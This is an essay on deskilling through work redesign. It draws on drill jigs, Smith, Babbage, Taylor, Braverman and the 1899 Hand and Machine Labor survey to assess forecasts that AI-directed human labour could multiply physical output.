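# Deskilling by redesigning work instead of instructing workers

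## What it means to design the skill out of a job

Deskilling means changing a job so that people with less training can do it to the required standard. Economic historians mostly use the word for what happened to manufacturing in the nineteenth century, when factories took over from artisans' shops. In the long-standing account that Atack, Margo and Rhode (2023), in *De-skilling*, set out to examine, semi-skilled machine operatives and unskilled workers displaced the craft workers, with a reduced force of mechanics to look after the machinery. (The word has another use, for a person who loses a skill through lack of practice. That is a different subject.)

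There are two ways to get a novice, someone with little or no training or practice in a task, through skilled work. Instruction, such as driving lessons, tells or shows the novice what to do while the task stays the same. Redesign, such as fitting an automatic gearbox, changes the product, tools, layout or sequence of the work so that the task needs less skill. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh draws the same distinction for living things in general in *Adapting the Environment Instead of Oneself*, which focuses on changing the environment. A creature that does badly on rocky ground can become more agile, or it can make a path.

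Instructing workers and redesigning their work differ most when a job depends on tacit knowledge, which a skilled person uses but cannot fully put into words. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, could not explain how they stay upright. An instructor can teach part of such a skill by explaining and demonstrating it, but the learner has to pick up the rest through practice. Redesign tries to change the job so that workers don't need the part that has to be learned through practice.

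### Four holes in a bracket

A workshop needs several hundred steel brackets that bolt to machine frames. Each bracket must have four holes that line up with four holes already in the frame. If one hole is slightly out of place, the bolt will not go in.

A skilled worker does this on a drill press, a machine that holds a spinning drill upright over a table and lowers it when the operator pulls a lever. Jennings's *8.10 Drilling*, a chapter of a machining textbook, breaks the job into 22 steps, and much of the work comes before any drilling. The worker coats the steel with blue dye, scratches fine lines through the dye to mark the positions, and punches a dimple where two lines cross. Without the dimple, the drill can "walk" away from the mark, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Part Layout*. Next the worker clamps the bracket in a vise and works out the right spindle speed for the size of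 the tool. To start the hole, the worker gently lowers a small spotting drill with one hand while sliding the loose vise with the other until the punch mark is exactly under the tip. The worker then switches to the main drill, pushes lightly at first, then harder until a curling chip comes off the cutting edge, backs the drill out now and then to break the chips, and eases off as the tip starts to come through the far side.

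A skilled worker who stands behind a novice at the machine, free to talk but not to touch anything, can still pass on a good deal. The adviser can give the dimensions, the order of the steps and the spindle speed, and can spot a crooked line before the punch comes down. Simple rules are also easy to pass on. Jennings advises clamping the work to the table, or fitting a stop, for any tool over half an inch, because a drill that size can catch the part and pull the vise out of the operator's grip. The adviser can even put some of the feel of the job into words. "Push until the chip curls" gives the novice something to look for in place of a sensation in the arm.

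The phrases "light force" and "as the tool begins to break through" don't specify exactly how hard to press or how early to ease off. The adviser can say "ease off" at the right instant, but the novice still has to do it by hand. The job is also no smaller, because every bracket still has four chances to scratch a line in the wrong place, let the punch slip, or start the drill off-center.

Jones (1920) warns in *Jig and Fixture Design*, a manual for machine shops, that drilling from marked-out lines takes time and leaves some variation between parts. He does not limit the warning to beginners.

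*The Intelligent Use of Space* (Kirsh, 1995) illustrates what advice can and cannot do with an imaginary oracle, a device that instantly and correctly answers questions such as "what should I do next?" The oracle saves its owner a great deal of thinking, but it cannot slice or fry an egg. Likewise, an ideal adviser at the drill press could know the center of each hole to a thousandth of an inch but could not hold the drill there.

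A drill jig holds a part and guides the drill so that the hole falls in the right place. Jones describes one for drilling four small holes that would almost work for the bracket. A pin in the middle of the jig enters a hole that an earlier operation has left in the part. An oblong bracket would also need a stop along one edge, or it could swivel on the pin. A hinged cover closes over the part, and a latch clamps it shut. The cover holds four bushings, which are steel sleeves that guide the drill. The novice drops the bracket over the pin, closes the cover, and runs the drill down through each sleeve in turn, and no longer needs the dye, the lines or the punch.

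So the sleeves determine where the operator drills. They also determine the angle, provided the jig sits properly on the table, which is why it has accurately finished feet. Jones gives the example of a casting with three holes in its base and another hole tilted by 5 degrees. The jig for it has feet cut to match the tilt, so the operator only has to stand it on them. Without the jig, somebody would have to set up each casting with considerable care. A sleeve does not limit how deep the drill goes, so where a hole must end partway through the metal, Jones recommends an adjustable stop on the drill press spindle, which somebody sets beforehand so that the novice doesn't have to judge depth.

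The novice still has to make other judgements. Metal chips collect in the jig, and a chip under the bracket will tilt it. Clamping can bend the part or the jig, which puts the holes out of line. A careful designer places each clamp opposite a solid support, but if the clamp is a screw, the operator still decides how hard to tighten it. The drill also wears out. Student workshop notes from the University of Minnesota tell users to check whether the bit is dull and to avoid pressing too hard, neither of which a jig does for them. Rough castings vary in shape, so Jones wants some of the points that position them to be adjustable, and somebody has to adjust them. The operator also has to look for cracks, because a cracked casting may fit the jig as well as a sound one.

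### Who has the skill now

Somebody had to put those four sleeves in the right places, and Machinery's *Precision Locating and Dividing Methods* (1914) describes how toolmakers commonly did it. The toolmaker marks the hole centers on the jig plate, drills a screw hole at each, and attaches a "button", a small steel cylinder ground to an exact diameter. The hole through the button is wider than its screw, so the button can shift slightly. The toolmaker moves the buttons into position and checks each pair with a micrometer, measuring across the outside of both and subtracting one diameter to get the distance between centers. The plate then goes onto a lathe, with a dial indicator touching one of the buttons. The toolmaker adjusts the plate until the needle stays still as the plate turns, which shows that the button is centered on the lathe's axis. The toolmaker then removes the button, bores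 the hole in its place, and repeats the process for the next one. The method's accuracy, according to Machinery, is "limited only by the skill and painstaking care of the workman."

Making the jig is the skilled worker's job from the start of the example, done to a finer standard. The measuring and marking are done once, in the toolroom, and the jig reproduces them in several hundred brackets. It reproduces any mistakes too, so Jones wants every jig tested before the shop uses it. Deciding what the jig should look like also takes skill. Jones calls the designer's judgement the most important point of all and says that no definite rules can cover all cases, which sounds a lot like tacit knowledge. The novice doesn't need that judgement because the designer has already used it in designing the jig.

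A jig also works for only one part. If one hole in the bracket moves by half an inch, the jig needs rebuilding, whereas the adviser just reads out a different number. The same limitation applies to tooling in general, meaning the jigs, fixtures, dies, molds and gauges made for producing one part or product. The US Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Special Tooling* (1996) includes it in the definition, which covers items so specialized that, without substantial alteration, they can be used only for particular parts or services.

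Other kinds of tooling replace different judgements. A fixture holds a part in the right position while someone works on it or assembles it, but does not guide the tool. On a milling machine, for example, the operator may set the cutter against a reference block on the fixture. Carr Lane Mfg.'s *Jig & Fixture Definitions* contrasts this with the jig's sleeves. Dies and molds are shaped tools that form metal or plastic by pressing, casting or injection, so the operator does not have to shape anything by hand. A gauge checks a size or position. For the bracket, the gauge could be a plate with four pegs. If the bracket drops over the pegs, the holes are good.

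Good enough tooling makes parts interchangeable, so that any part fits any assembly of its type without filing or other adjustment. Thomas Jefferson saw this in France in 1785 and described it in a letter, *Jefferson to Jay Regarding Debt, Postal Service, and Musket Technology*. An inventor had laid out the pieces of fifty musket locks, the firing mechanisms, in compartments. Jefferson, who was not a gunsmith, picked up pieces at random, put several locks together himself, and found that they fitted perfectly. The inventor had made the parts with tools he had designed himself, and Jefferson expected him to need two or three years before he could supply muskets in any quantity.

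For Jones, interchangeable parts need only be enough alike for their purpose, not identical. A jig could not guarantee identical parts. As the old shop manual *Jigs And Fixtures* points out, the sleeve has to be slightly wider than the drill, and that slack can make the work less accurate.

A novice may still put the bracket in upside down. Jones reports that such mistakes were common in shops with a lot of cheap labor, and that they ruined parts other people had already worked on for a long time. He recommends making the jig "fool-proof", so that the part fits only the correct way. Manufacturers now call this error-proofing, or poka-yoke, a Japanese term associated with the engineer Shigeo Shingo. It means a device or design feature that makes a mistake impossible or reveals it at once. Jones gives the four-footed jig as an example of revealing a mistake. It rocks if there is a chip under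 one foot, whereas a three-footed jig still sits firmly and the operator drills a crooked hole without noticing.

### Five things to change

Adding a drill jig changes the tools. Redesign can also change the product, the order of the steps, the workplace and how results are checked, and a kitchen or a hallway has examples of each.

A child who cannot tie a bow can fasten a shoe that has a hook-and-loop strap, because the shoemaker has changed the product. The bracket could be changed in a similar way, with slots instead of round holes, so that a small error in position would no longer matter. The change can also be to the tool, as with an egg slicer, which lets someone with no knife skills cut even slices.

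Changing the order of steps can also reduce the skill a job needs, though this is less obvious. Kirsh watched short-order cooks set out the eggs, cut mushrooms and bread before starting an order, so that they had less to do and decide once the pan was hot. Factories take this further with the division of labour, splitting a job into small tasks, each done repeatedly by a different worker. The workplace can carry information as well. In Kirsh's kitchen, vegetables are washed by the sink and chopped at a board where the knives are, so a cook who walks in halfway through can tell what a tomato needs next from where it is lying. Equipment can reduce the need for checking, as when a kettle whistles at the boil so that nobody has to watch it.

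The border between instruction and redesign is not perfectly sharp, since the kettle's whistle is part of the equipment but only informs. Kirsh separates physical jigs, which restrict what a person can do, from informational ones, which only draw attention to something. A device is informational if his oracle, a perfect adviser, could replace it. The oracle could replace the whistle but not the steel sleeve. Both count as redesign in the sense used so far, because somebody changed the equipment, but they take different burdens off the novice. Skilled people make small jigs of both kinds as they work. The line scratched in the blue dye is a cue, and the punched dimple physically steers the drill.

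This matters for artificial intelligence because a system without a body could still act in the physical world through people. It might follow their work through a camera and tell them through an earpiece what to do next. AI-directed labour here means physical work done by people whose actions an AI system plans and guides, and some forecasts of AI's effects rely on it. Such a system would have the role of the adviser behind the novice at the drill press, and would come closer to Kirsh's oracle as it became more capable. The question is whether its advice would be enough, or whether somebody would first have to make the jigs, and how long that would take.

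## Theories of redesigned work and the claim about AI-directed labour

Economists and managers were arguing about why redesigned work produces gains long before anyone thought of using an AI as the adviser, and they still disagree. Anyone who forecasts what AI-directed labour could achieve has to accept at least one of their explanations.

### Smith's pins and Babbage's wages

In the first chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), *Of the Division of Labor*, Adam Smith guesses that a man untrained in pin-making could scarcely make one pin a day, and certainly not twenty. The work involved about eighteen operations, and Smith had seen a small workshop where ten men divided them. Together they could make more than 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each.

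Smith gives three reasons for the difference. People who repeat one operation get faster at it. A blacksmith who has never made nails manages two or three hundred bad ones a day, while Smith had seen boys who had only ever made nails make over 2,300. People who stay at one job also lose no time changing tools and getting started again. And people who think about a single operation all day are likely to find an easier way to do it. Smith tells of a boy, employed to open and shut a valve on an early steam engine, who tied a string from the valve handle to another part of the machine so that the valve worked by itself and he could go and play.

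The boy's string redesigned the work by removing a task that had needed someone's attention. The nail-makers' case is closer to the opposite, because they had become experts at one narrow job, and a novice who replaced them would make only two hundred bad nails a day. So Smith gives a reason to expect more output per worker wherever a job can be split, but not a reason to expect that the workers will need less skill. His pin comparison can't separate the effects of training and division of labour, because the lone worker lacks training and familiarity with the machinery as well as nine colleagues.

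Charles Babbage, the mathematician who designed mechanical computers, toured many factories and thought Smith had left out the most important reason for dividing labour. In *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832) he points out that the advantage in speed fades, because after three or four years workers who do several processes are not far behind those who do only one. His own principle concerns wages. The steps of a job need different amounts of skill and strength. A worker who does the whole job must be skilled and strong enough for the hardest step, and the employer pays that worker's rate for the easy steps too. An employer who splits the job can buy only the skill and strength each step needs, which saves money even if nobody works faster.

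Babbage illustrated the principle with English wages for making a pound of pins (5,546 pins). The table gives his figures, with times in minutes and wages in pence.

| Step | Worker | Minutes | Day's wage | Labour cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing the wire | Man | 22 | 39 | 1.25 |
| Straightening it | Woman | 18 | 12 | 0.28 |
| | Girl | 18 | 6 | 0.14 |
| Pointing | Man | 18 | 63 | 1.78 |
| Twisting wire for heads | Boy | 2 | 4.5 | 0.01 |
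| Cutting the heads | Man | 2 | 64.5 | 0.21 |
| Fixing the heads on | Woman | 240 | 15 | 5.00 |
| Tinning | Man | 6 | 72 | 0.67 |
| | Woman | 6 | 36 | 0.33 |
| Sticking pins in paper | Woman | 128 | 18 | 3.20 |
| Total | | 461 | | 12.87 |

The man who tins the pins earns the most, at 72 pence a day, or 6 pence an hour if the day is twelve hours long. If he made the whole pound of pins himself just as quickly, his 7.69 hours would cost 46.14 pence, against 12.87 pence when the work is divided. That is about 3.6 times as much, although Babbage writes three and three-quarters. The three steps that need a highly paid man (pointing, cutting the heads and tinning) take only about a seventeenth of the time.

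Babbage openly uses wages as a measure of skill in his calculation. This measure is doubtful for fixing heads, the biggest item in the table. Women usually fixed ten to fifteen thousand heads a day, the best could fix twenty thousand with great effort, and children fixed far fewer, depending on their skill. The job was poorly paid, but it took practice to do quickly. Some of the saving arises because employers paid women and children less than men for reasons other than skill.

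Babbage's principle predicts the largest savings where one step needs a lot of skill but very little time. In needle-making, his favourite case, one highly paid worker tempered three or four thousand needles at once, while children paid sixpence a day did other steps.

Babbage's best example of opening skilled work to novices is the making of mathematical tables during the French Revolution. The government wanted an enormous set of them, and Gaspard de Prony, who was in charge, thought of a plan after opening Smith's book in a shop at the chapter about pins. Five or six leading mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight people with a good grasp of mathematics turned the formulas into starting numbers. Between sixty and eighty others then only added and subtracted.

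Addition is enough because the differences between the entries follow a pattern. The square numbers 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 are 3, 5, 7 and 9 apart, and those gaps always grow by 2. Someone who knows the first square (1), the first gap (3) and the amount by which the gaps grow (2) can continue the table by addition alone. Nine-tenths of the people in the largest group knew no arithmetic beyond adding and subtracting, and they usually made fewer mistakes than colleagues who knew more. The mathematicians had reduced the problem to addition and subtraction instead of teaching these workers more mathematics.

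Babbage compares Prony's first group to a person planning a cotton mill, the second to the engineers who build the machines, and the third to the workers who run them. Prony's first two groups worked entirely on paper, which an AI without a body could also do, but a mill's engineers have to build machines out of iron.

### Taylor and the man with the watch

In *Principles of Scientific Management*, the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor (1911) admits that managers know less about the work than the workers do. Craftsmen had passed their methods on by word of mouth or example, so a shop might have fifty or a hundred ways of doing each small part of a job. Taylor wanted managers to collect this knowledge and reduce it to rules. He also wanted them to take over the planning, partly because, he argued, a man cannot work at a machine and a desk at the same time.

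In rough outline, Taylor's investigator finds ten or fifteen people who are especially good at a job, breaks down what each of them does into elementary movements, and notes the tools they use. He times each movement with a stopwatch, discards the useless ones, and picks the quickest way of doing the rest. These movements and the best tools become the standard method for everybody. A planning office then writes out each worker's task at least a day ahead, usually on an instruction card that gives the work, the method and the time allowed. Workers who finish correctly within the time earn a bonus of 30 to 100 percent. Taylor says in a footnote that the records for an ordinary machine shop fill thousands of pages.

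Workers did not always believe the times on their cards. New Learning Online's *Taylor on Scientific Management* describes a worker who compared the times on his card with his own experience and concluded that they were impossible. The next day Taylor would come back with a stopwatch to show that the job could be done in that time.

Taylor's system combines instruction with redesign. It gives workers instruction cards, but it also redesigns the work by standardising tools and having other people do the preparatory work before a mechanic starts. In his best-known case, he concluded that a labourer shifts the most in a day with about 21 pounds on the shovel. The company therefore issued small shovels for heavy ore and large ones for light ash, so that labourers would lift about the right load without anyone telling them to.

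Taylor's most famous story is almost entirely about instruction, and it is about as close as the early literature comes to an AI directing a worker through an earpiece. In 1899 the Bethlehem steelworks had 80,000 tons of pig iron to load onto railroad cars, in bars weighing about 92 pounds. According to Taylor, each man in the gang was loading 12½ long tons a day, and he decided that a first-class man should load 47. He watched the 75 men for several days, picked four, looked into their characters, and chose one he calls Schmidt, whose pay would rise from $1.15 a day to $1.85. In *The Principles of Scientific Management*, a man with a watch then stands over Schmidt and tells him when to pick up a bar, when to walk and when to rest. By half past five Schmidt has loaded 47½ tons, which is over 1,150 bars, or about one every half-minute for ten hours.

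Historians don't trust Taylor's story about Schmidt. Wrege and Hodgetts (2000), in *Frederick W. Taylor's 1899 pig iron observations*, worked almost entirely from primary sources and concluded that the anecdote was wrong. A *Letter to the Editor* of a management history journal partly blames Morris Cooke, a colleague of Taylor's who assembled material for the book and embellished the stories from Taylor's talks. Schmidt was based on a real man, whom ExplorePAHistory, a website on Pennsylvania's past, identifies as Henry Noll.

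Even if the story were true, it would show little about skill. Taylor had chosen one man out of 75 for his stamina and his interest in money, then raised his pay by about 60 percent, so nobody could say how much the coaching added. Carrying iron up a plank also requires little of the touch needed to work the drill press. Good advice about when to rest might well help a strong man last the day, but Taylor claimed that his principles would work for every kind of labour, from the crudest to the most intricate.

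### Braverman and his critics

Harry Braverman had been a coppersmith before he went into publishing, and he read Taylor's programme as a plan for taking power away from people like him. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), he argued that an employer buys a worker's time and then has to get work out of it. If only the worker knows how to do the job, the worker has considerable control over how long it takes. Managers therefore have a reason to collect that knowledge, keep the planning in the office and dictate each step, apart from any gain in efficiency. Braverman also accepted Babbage's point that dividing a job into parts lets employers pay less for the skill it requires. He expected craft jobs to break up into a few planning jobs and a mass of jobs that almost anyone could learn quickly.

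Much of the time Babbage and Braverman predict the same thing, so telling them apart requires a workplace where leaving the planning to the workers costs no more than giving it to someone else. Braverman thought he had found one in shops with numerically controlled machine tools, which follow a coded program. He argued that machinists could have learned to write the programs, but managers gave the programming to office staff and left the machinists to load and watch the machines. A manager might answer with Babbage's argument, that a machinist who is busy programming isn't running an expensive machine.

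One of the critics' objections is that skill lost from one job may reappear in another, as it did with the drill jig and the toolmaker who made it. Someone who counted only press operators would see only the loss. Only data on whole workforces can show whether skill has declined overall, and a US government survey published in 1899 is an early source of such data.

Workers also keep know-how that no manager has written down. For *Know-How on the Job* (1978), the sociologist Ken Kusterer studied supposedly unskilled jobs, including machine operating in a paper-products plant. He found that the operators had learned a great deal about their materials and machines, and that production depended on this knowledge. New equipment can also require new skills. In *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), Shoshana Zuboff describes pulp mill workers who had judged the process by touch and smell and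 now had to work out what was happening from figures on a screen.

Most of this counts against Braverman's claim about the general trend in work, but not against the narrower claim that a particular redesign can let a particular novice do a job. The example of Kusterer's operators does bear on that claim. If even routine machine work relies on things people pick up on the job, a redesigned line may be harder for newcomers than its designer thinks.

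An AI with cameras on every bench might collect some of that knowledge, but the workers might not cooperate. Taylor believed that in nineteen out of twenty workplaces, workers deliberately went slowly while pretending to go fast, because they thought hard work was against their interests. Workers who expect a system to use their methods to speed them up have the same reason to hide those methods.

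### How the tenfold forecast is built

In May 2025 Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, published *The Industrial Explosion*. It describes three stages of very fast physical growth, beginning with AI-directed human labour, followed by robot factories and then nanotechnology. Davidson and Hadshar think the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold. It comes first because it needs only better thinking from the AI, not new robots.

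Davidson and Hadshar suggest several ways AI-directed labour might work. Workers could carry phones or other sensors, and the AI would advise each of them in real time. The AI could also use the recordings to improve how whole factories and industries run, and coordinate large numbers of people on a complicated project. The advice is instruction, improving the process is at least partly redesign, and coordination is mostly the planning that Taylor wanted his office to do.

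The estimate has three main factors.

- The best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. In one study of mostly manual jobs, a worker one standard deviation above the mean produced 1.2 times the mean. Going out to three standard deviations, roughly the best worker in 700, gives 1.6 times. A similar study gives 1.9.
- The best firms are about 3 times as productive as the average. Three papers on differences between firms give 1.7 to 3.7 times for a firm two standard deviations above the mean.
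- People whose thinking jobs have gone to AI would move into manual work, which might double the number of hands.

Multiplying these gives 9 with the lower figure for workers and 12 with the higher one. Davidson and Hadshar also round up, because they think an AI might help people exceed the best performance seen today. They say they are uncertain about the sizes. Using the full range for firms gives a product of about 5 to about 15.

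The largest factor comes from firms, and the forecasters attribute it to better planning and organisation. They stop at two standard deviations because an AI without advanced robots would be slower to improve things like the quality of equipment. Without the firm-level factor, and before rounding up, the estimate falls to between 3 and 4 times, and half of that multiplication comes from having more people. Instructing individual workers accounts for a factor of 2 at most, so the tenfold figure is not a forecast of what an earpiece could do.

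The factors may also overlap. Some firms are presumably more productive because they have better workers, so multiplying the two factors counts the same advantage twice. Doubling the workforce won't double output unless the new workers have machines to use or the existing machines run for longer.

Of the factors, the one for extra people depends most on novices. The studies of worker output compare people who already do the job, but an accountant who has never held a welding torch is much further in skill from the average welder than the average welder is from the best. Counting each added accountant as a full welder assumes that guidance, redesign or ordinary training has already closed that gap.

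Commenters on the version of *The Industrial Explosion* posted on the forum LessWrong questioned its numbers. David Manheim objected that the estimate assumes a normal distribution of worker output. If a few workers are many times better than the rest, the possible gain is larger. Benjamin Todd replied that studies usually do find normal distributions, except in some elite knowledge jobs. Another reader doubted that the manual workforce could double quickly, because manual workers already far outnumber knowledge workers worldwide, and many people who lose office jobs might prefer unemployment or a basic income to construction work. This reader seems to have the better case, at least for the world as a whole.

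Davidson and Hadshar add in a footnote that wages might become more equal if an AI directs people's movements, because workers would be easier to substitute for one another. They also concede that people might lose some freedom in exchange for the extra productivity. Both points resemble Braverman's arguments about deskilling.

### Hands or machines

One commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* rejected the whole first stage, arguing that you can't micromanage someone into being good at a physical task. People need to build muscle memory, and they won't get the chance if an AI keeps changing the process. The commenter thought it would be easier to take over an old factory, adapt existing machines and drones, and train an AI to run them in simulation.

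The muscle memory objection applies to the drill press but is weaker for a redesigned job. Someone using the jig has much less to learn and can also learn the next jig quickly. The forecast allows for process improvement, so it doesn't depend on micromanagement.

Existing machinery may be a worse substitute than the commenter thinks. Davidson and Hadshar note that most equipment today is made for human operators, and they count fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots produced by the time they wrote. An old machine with a new controller still needs something to hold the part, and a new part often needs new tooling whether a person or a machine loads it. Where suitable machines already exist, though, the commenter is probably right that an AI would use them first.

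That leads to a further dispute about whether an advanced AI would know what machines to build. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that it would. The article claims that AGI, meaning AI that can do the cognitive work people do, could also do physical work because building the machinery it needs is relatively straightforward. One argument for this view is that a machine seldom has to copy the human hand. Engineers can bolt a screwdriver to its arm, and designers can change a product so that parts slide onto locating pins. If the first version fails, engineers can see where and fix it.

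The doubts concern jobs like routing floppy cables or plugging in a connector behind a panel by feel, which people still mostly do by hand. Learning from failures also takes time, because each trial needs a physical machine. Davidson and Hadshar themselves say that data on physical tasks is expensive to gather, and that a lack of experimental equipment may hold back some kinds of technology.

Locating pins and connectors that fit only one way make a job easier for an untrained person as well as for a robot. An AI that is good at designing work for robots would therefore be good at designing it for novices. Babbage thought that many early manufacturing ventures may have failed because too few people knew machinery well and could make mechanical drawings. An AI could quickly make up for that particular shortage.

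### Predictions that separate the views

If Taylor was right about all kinds of labour, guidance alone should bring a novice close to an expert. Testing this means keeping the product and tools the same, giving novices the best available advice, and comparing their work with skilled workers'. If tacit knowledge matters as much as the drill press example suggests, the advice should prevent wrong dimensions and out-of-order steps, but the novices should still break drills. Trials in which AI systems manage staff don't test this unless someone also measures how well the staff do the physical work without the AI.

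The other prediction is that toolmaking would limit how fast an AI could redesign work. Suppose a set of tooling takes two weeks to design and ten to make, try out and correct. An AI that designed it instantly would save two weeks. To save much more, it would have to speed up the toolroom, where the work still takes skilled workers. If it tried to do that by advising novices, it would again be relying on guidance alone, in a job where small errors in the tooling are repeated in every part it makes.

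## What records of early factories show about skill

By the 1890s the men who remembered how to make things the old way were dying, and the US Congress wanted their knowledge recorded. In 1894 it told the Commissioner of Labor, Carroll Wright, to find out how much more people produced with machinery than by hand. His staff spent five years on the Hand and Machine Labor study, which was published in 1899 and ran to almost 1,600 pages, mostly tables. Wright regretted that nobody could add up the results, and nobody did for more than a century, until Atack and colleagues digitised the tables.

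The survey is useful because it compares two ways of doing the same piece of work. A census can show that a town has fewer craftsmen than it used to, but that may be because the town now makes something else.

### One shoemaker and 173 factory tasks

Wright's agents covered 626 manufactured products. For each one, they visited a factory with the newest machinery and wrote down every task in order, with the worker's occupation, the tools, the source of power and the time taken. Then they did the same at a craft shop that made that product.

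Atack, Margo and Rhode (2019), in *"Automation" of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century*, trace men's medium-grade lace-up shoes through the tables. A shoemaker working alone made one pair in 72 tasks, while a factory made 1,500 pairs in 173 tasks, 80 of which used steam power. The agents scaled both sets of times to 100 pairs and matched each of the shoemaker's tasks by number to the factory task that did the same work. Cutting out the sock linings, for example, was the shoemaker's fifth task and the factory's sixth.

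Other tasks did not match one to one. Choosing the leather was one task for the shoemaker but eight for the factory, which took the parts of a shoe from different hides and had to make them look alike. Conversely, a heavy sewing machine did in one operation what the shoemaker had done in two, with two differently shaped awls.

Some of the shoemaker's tasks had no equivalent in the factory. He traced each customer's feet and carved a last, the wooden form on which he built the shoe. This took 54 minutes a pair, or about 90 hours for the hundred pairs. The factory bought ready-made lasts in standard sizes and used them for thousands of pairs. This changed the product, because shoes were no longer fitted to individual customers. The factory also had tasks the shoemaker never needed, such as firing the steam engine. Across all the products, a third of factory tasks were new in this way. About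 a fifth of the new tasks were supervising people or inspecting and packing the goods, since no single worker was responsible for the finished article any more.

To study skill, Atack and colleagues kept only the craft tasks that had a factory counterpart, and vice versa. They also dropped foreign craft shops and any that already used water or steam power. That left 4,398 matched operations for 550 products. In about 77 percent of them, one craft task corresponded to one factory task.

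### Where the skilled time went

The survey gives 1,703 job titles but does not rate workers' skill. Atack and colleagues matched the titles to categories that the census later used. In this scheme, a skilled manual job needs long training or an apprenticeship, along with judgement and dexterity, while a semi-skilled job needs little or no training. The most common title, "machine hand", counts as semi-skilled.

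The table gives the average share of working time that skilled manual workers contributed to each operation.

| Matched operations | Number | Craft shop | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4,398 | 43.1% | 12.4% |
| With powered machinery in the factory | 2,432 | 44.0% | 8.3% |
| Without it | 1,966 | 41.9% | 17.5% |

Semi-skilled workers took over nearly all of that time. The change was usually all or nothing, with 30 percent of the operations passing completely from skilled workers to less skilled ones. Atack and colleagues count deskilling in about 36 percent of operations when they include partial changes.

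About 45 percent of the factory operations used no powered machinery. Surprisingly, skilled workers lost more than half of their share in those operations too, as the last row of the table shows.

The survey can show that less trained people were doing the work, but not that all these operations had become easier, because the job titles describe the workers and not the operations. The lone shoemaker counts as skilled, so all 72 of his tasks do too, including cutting out the sock linings, which was presumably one of the easier ones. If a factory gives the linings to a boy with the same scissors, the operation counts as deskilled although it is exactly as difficult as before. Some of the fall must be of this kind, as Babbage's principle predicts. The survey can't separate these cases from hard operations that somebody made easier.

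Deskilling also requires that the work still meet the standard, and in the survey it usually seems to have done so. The agents tried to choose products for which the factory version was no worse, so their judgments are weak evidence about factory goods in general. Among the products they chose, they judged the factory version better in cases that account for 63 percent of the operations, and the handmade version better in under 6 percent.

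### Verbs and steam engines

Comparing powered operations with unpowered ones isn't enough to show whether the steam engine caused the deskilling, because factory owners decided where to put the power, and their reasons may have been related to skill. Economists deal with this problem by looking for an "instrumental variable". Here that means something that made power more likely in some operations than in others, that no owner had chosen, and that had no connection with skill except through its effect on power.

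The survey describes nearly every operation with a word like "cutting" or "marking", and Atack and colleagues used these words to classify the operations. Without looking at the survey, a team member who was an expert in the history of technology sorted the words by whether anybody in the world could have mechanised that activity by 1900. The expert judged that cutting, sewing and stitching could have been mechanised, but making, overseeing and marking could not.

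Within the same product, operations from the first pile were about 32 percentage points more likely to have power than operations from the second. The published estimates imply that they were also about 3.2 points more likely to lose skill. If power is the only reason for this difference in skill loss, adding power to an operation made deskilling about 10 points more likely (3.2 divided by 0.32). Since 55 percent of the factory operations had power, it accounts for 5.6 of the 36 points, or 16 percent, with a margin of error from roughly 4 to 27 percent.

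The "only reason" step is doubtful. Marking and overseeing were hard to mechanize because they need judgement, which also makes them hard to hand to an untrained person, with or without an engine. If the verbs affect skill directly in this way, even 16 percent is too high.

The division of labour seems to explain much more. The average worker did 49 percent of the operations on a product in the craft shops and 9 percent in the factories. That difference accounts for about 45 percent of the deskilling, in a calculation that also allows for power and the larger scale of production. Atack and colleagues don't claim this estimate is causal, because for the division of labour they had no equivalent of the verbs. Factories that divided the work finely may have differed in other ways that nobody recorded.

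Atack, Margo and Rhode (2022), in *Mechanization Takes Command?*, found that a matched operation took on average only 17 percent as much labour time in the factory as in the craft shop. Power explains between a quarter and a third of that saving, depending on whether they use the verbs, and the division of labour explains about 16 percent. Engines apparently did more for speed than for deskilling, while the reverse was true of dividing the work. The operations left without power were nearly half the total and also got faster, although Wright had thought they were mostly "simple and unimportant".

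This should encourage anyone hoping to deskill work with an AI that has no body, because dividing up a job mostly means deciding who does what. But the approach suits large production runs. A typical factory run in the survey was about 15 times as large as the craft shop's, and it makes no sense to split shoemaking into 173 tasks to make one pair.

### What the agents could not see

The agents chose the most advanced factories they could find, not a random sample, so the survey probably exaggerates how far skill had fallen in manufacturing as a whole. For data on craft production, they found a working shop of the right date for only about a quarter of the products. For the rest, they looked for old records, or for employers and workmen who could describe how they had once made the product by hand. The craft figures are on average 27 years older than the factory ones, and one set goes back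 to 1813. A man could easily misremember how long he took to cut a sole three decades earlier, and nobody can check because Congress later had the original forms destroyed.

Excluding the unmatched tasks also excludes new skilled work, such as looking after the engines. Braverman's critics said that skill lost in one job may reappear in another, and the census is a better source for checking this. According to figures that Atack and colleagues cite, the share of skilled manual workers in American manufacturing fell by 17 percentage points between 1850 and 1910, while the share of operatives and labourers rose by only 7. The other 10 points must have gone mainly to white-collar staff. This shift is smaller and more mixed than the one on the shop floor.

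The job titles are probably the weakest part of the evidence, because a category defined as needing little or no training may contain jobs that take months to learn. The economist James Bessen thinks cotton weaving was one of them.

### Learning to watch three looms

The power loom took over the handloom weaver's work of raising and lowering the lengthwise threads, throwing the shuttle across, and packing each new thread into place. But somebody still had to put in a fresh bobbin every few minutes, tie broken threads, and stop the machine before a small fault ruined the cloth. Output fell in proportion to the time the loom stood idle. According to Bessen's *More Machines or Better Machines?* (2008), a new weaver might keep the loom running only a fifth of the time.

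Bessen used the payroll records of one weaving room at the Lawrence Company in Lowell, Massachusetts, from 1833 to 1855. The room had 144 looms throughout. New weavers improved quickly at first and then more slowly, over six months or longer. While learning, a beginner with two looms wove 2,783 fewer yards of cloth than an experienced weaver would have in the same time. A beginner with three looms wove 10,502 fewer yards, or nearly nine months' output from one loom.

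In 1842 the Lowell mills moved their weavers from two looms to three. Even experienced weavers couldn't keep up, so the mills slowed the machines by about 15 percent and took about a year and a half to return to the old speed. By 1855 the average weaver at the Lawrence Company tended 3.4 looms, up from 1.8 in 1835, and each loom still produced nearly four yards an hour. Output per weaver had grown by 2.9 percent a year. The mills were using the same looms with minor alterations, and Bessen attributes at most 0.3 percentage points of that growth to inventions and most of the rest to learning.

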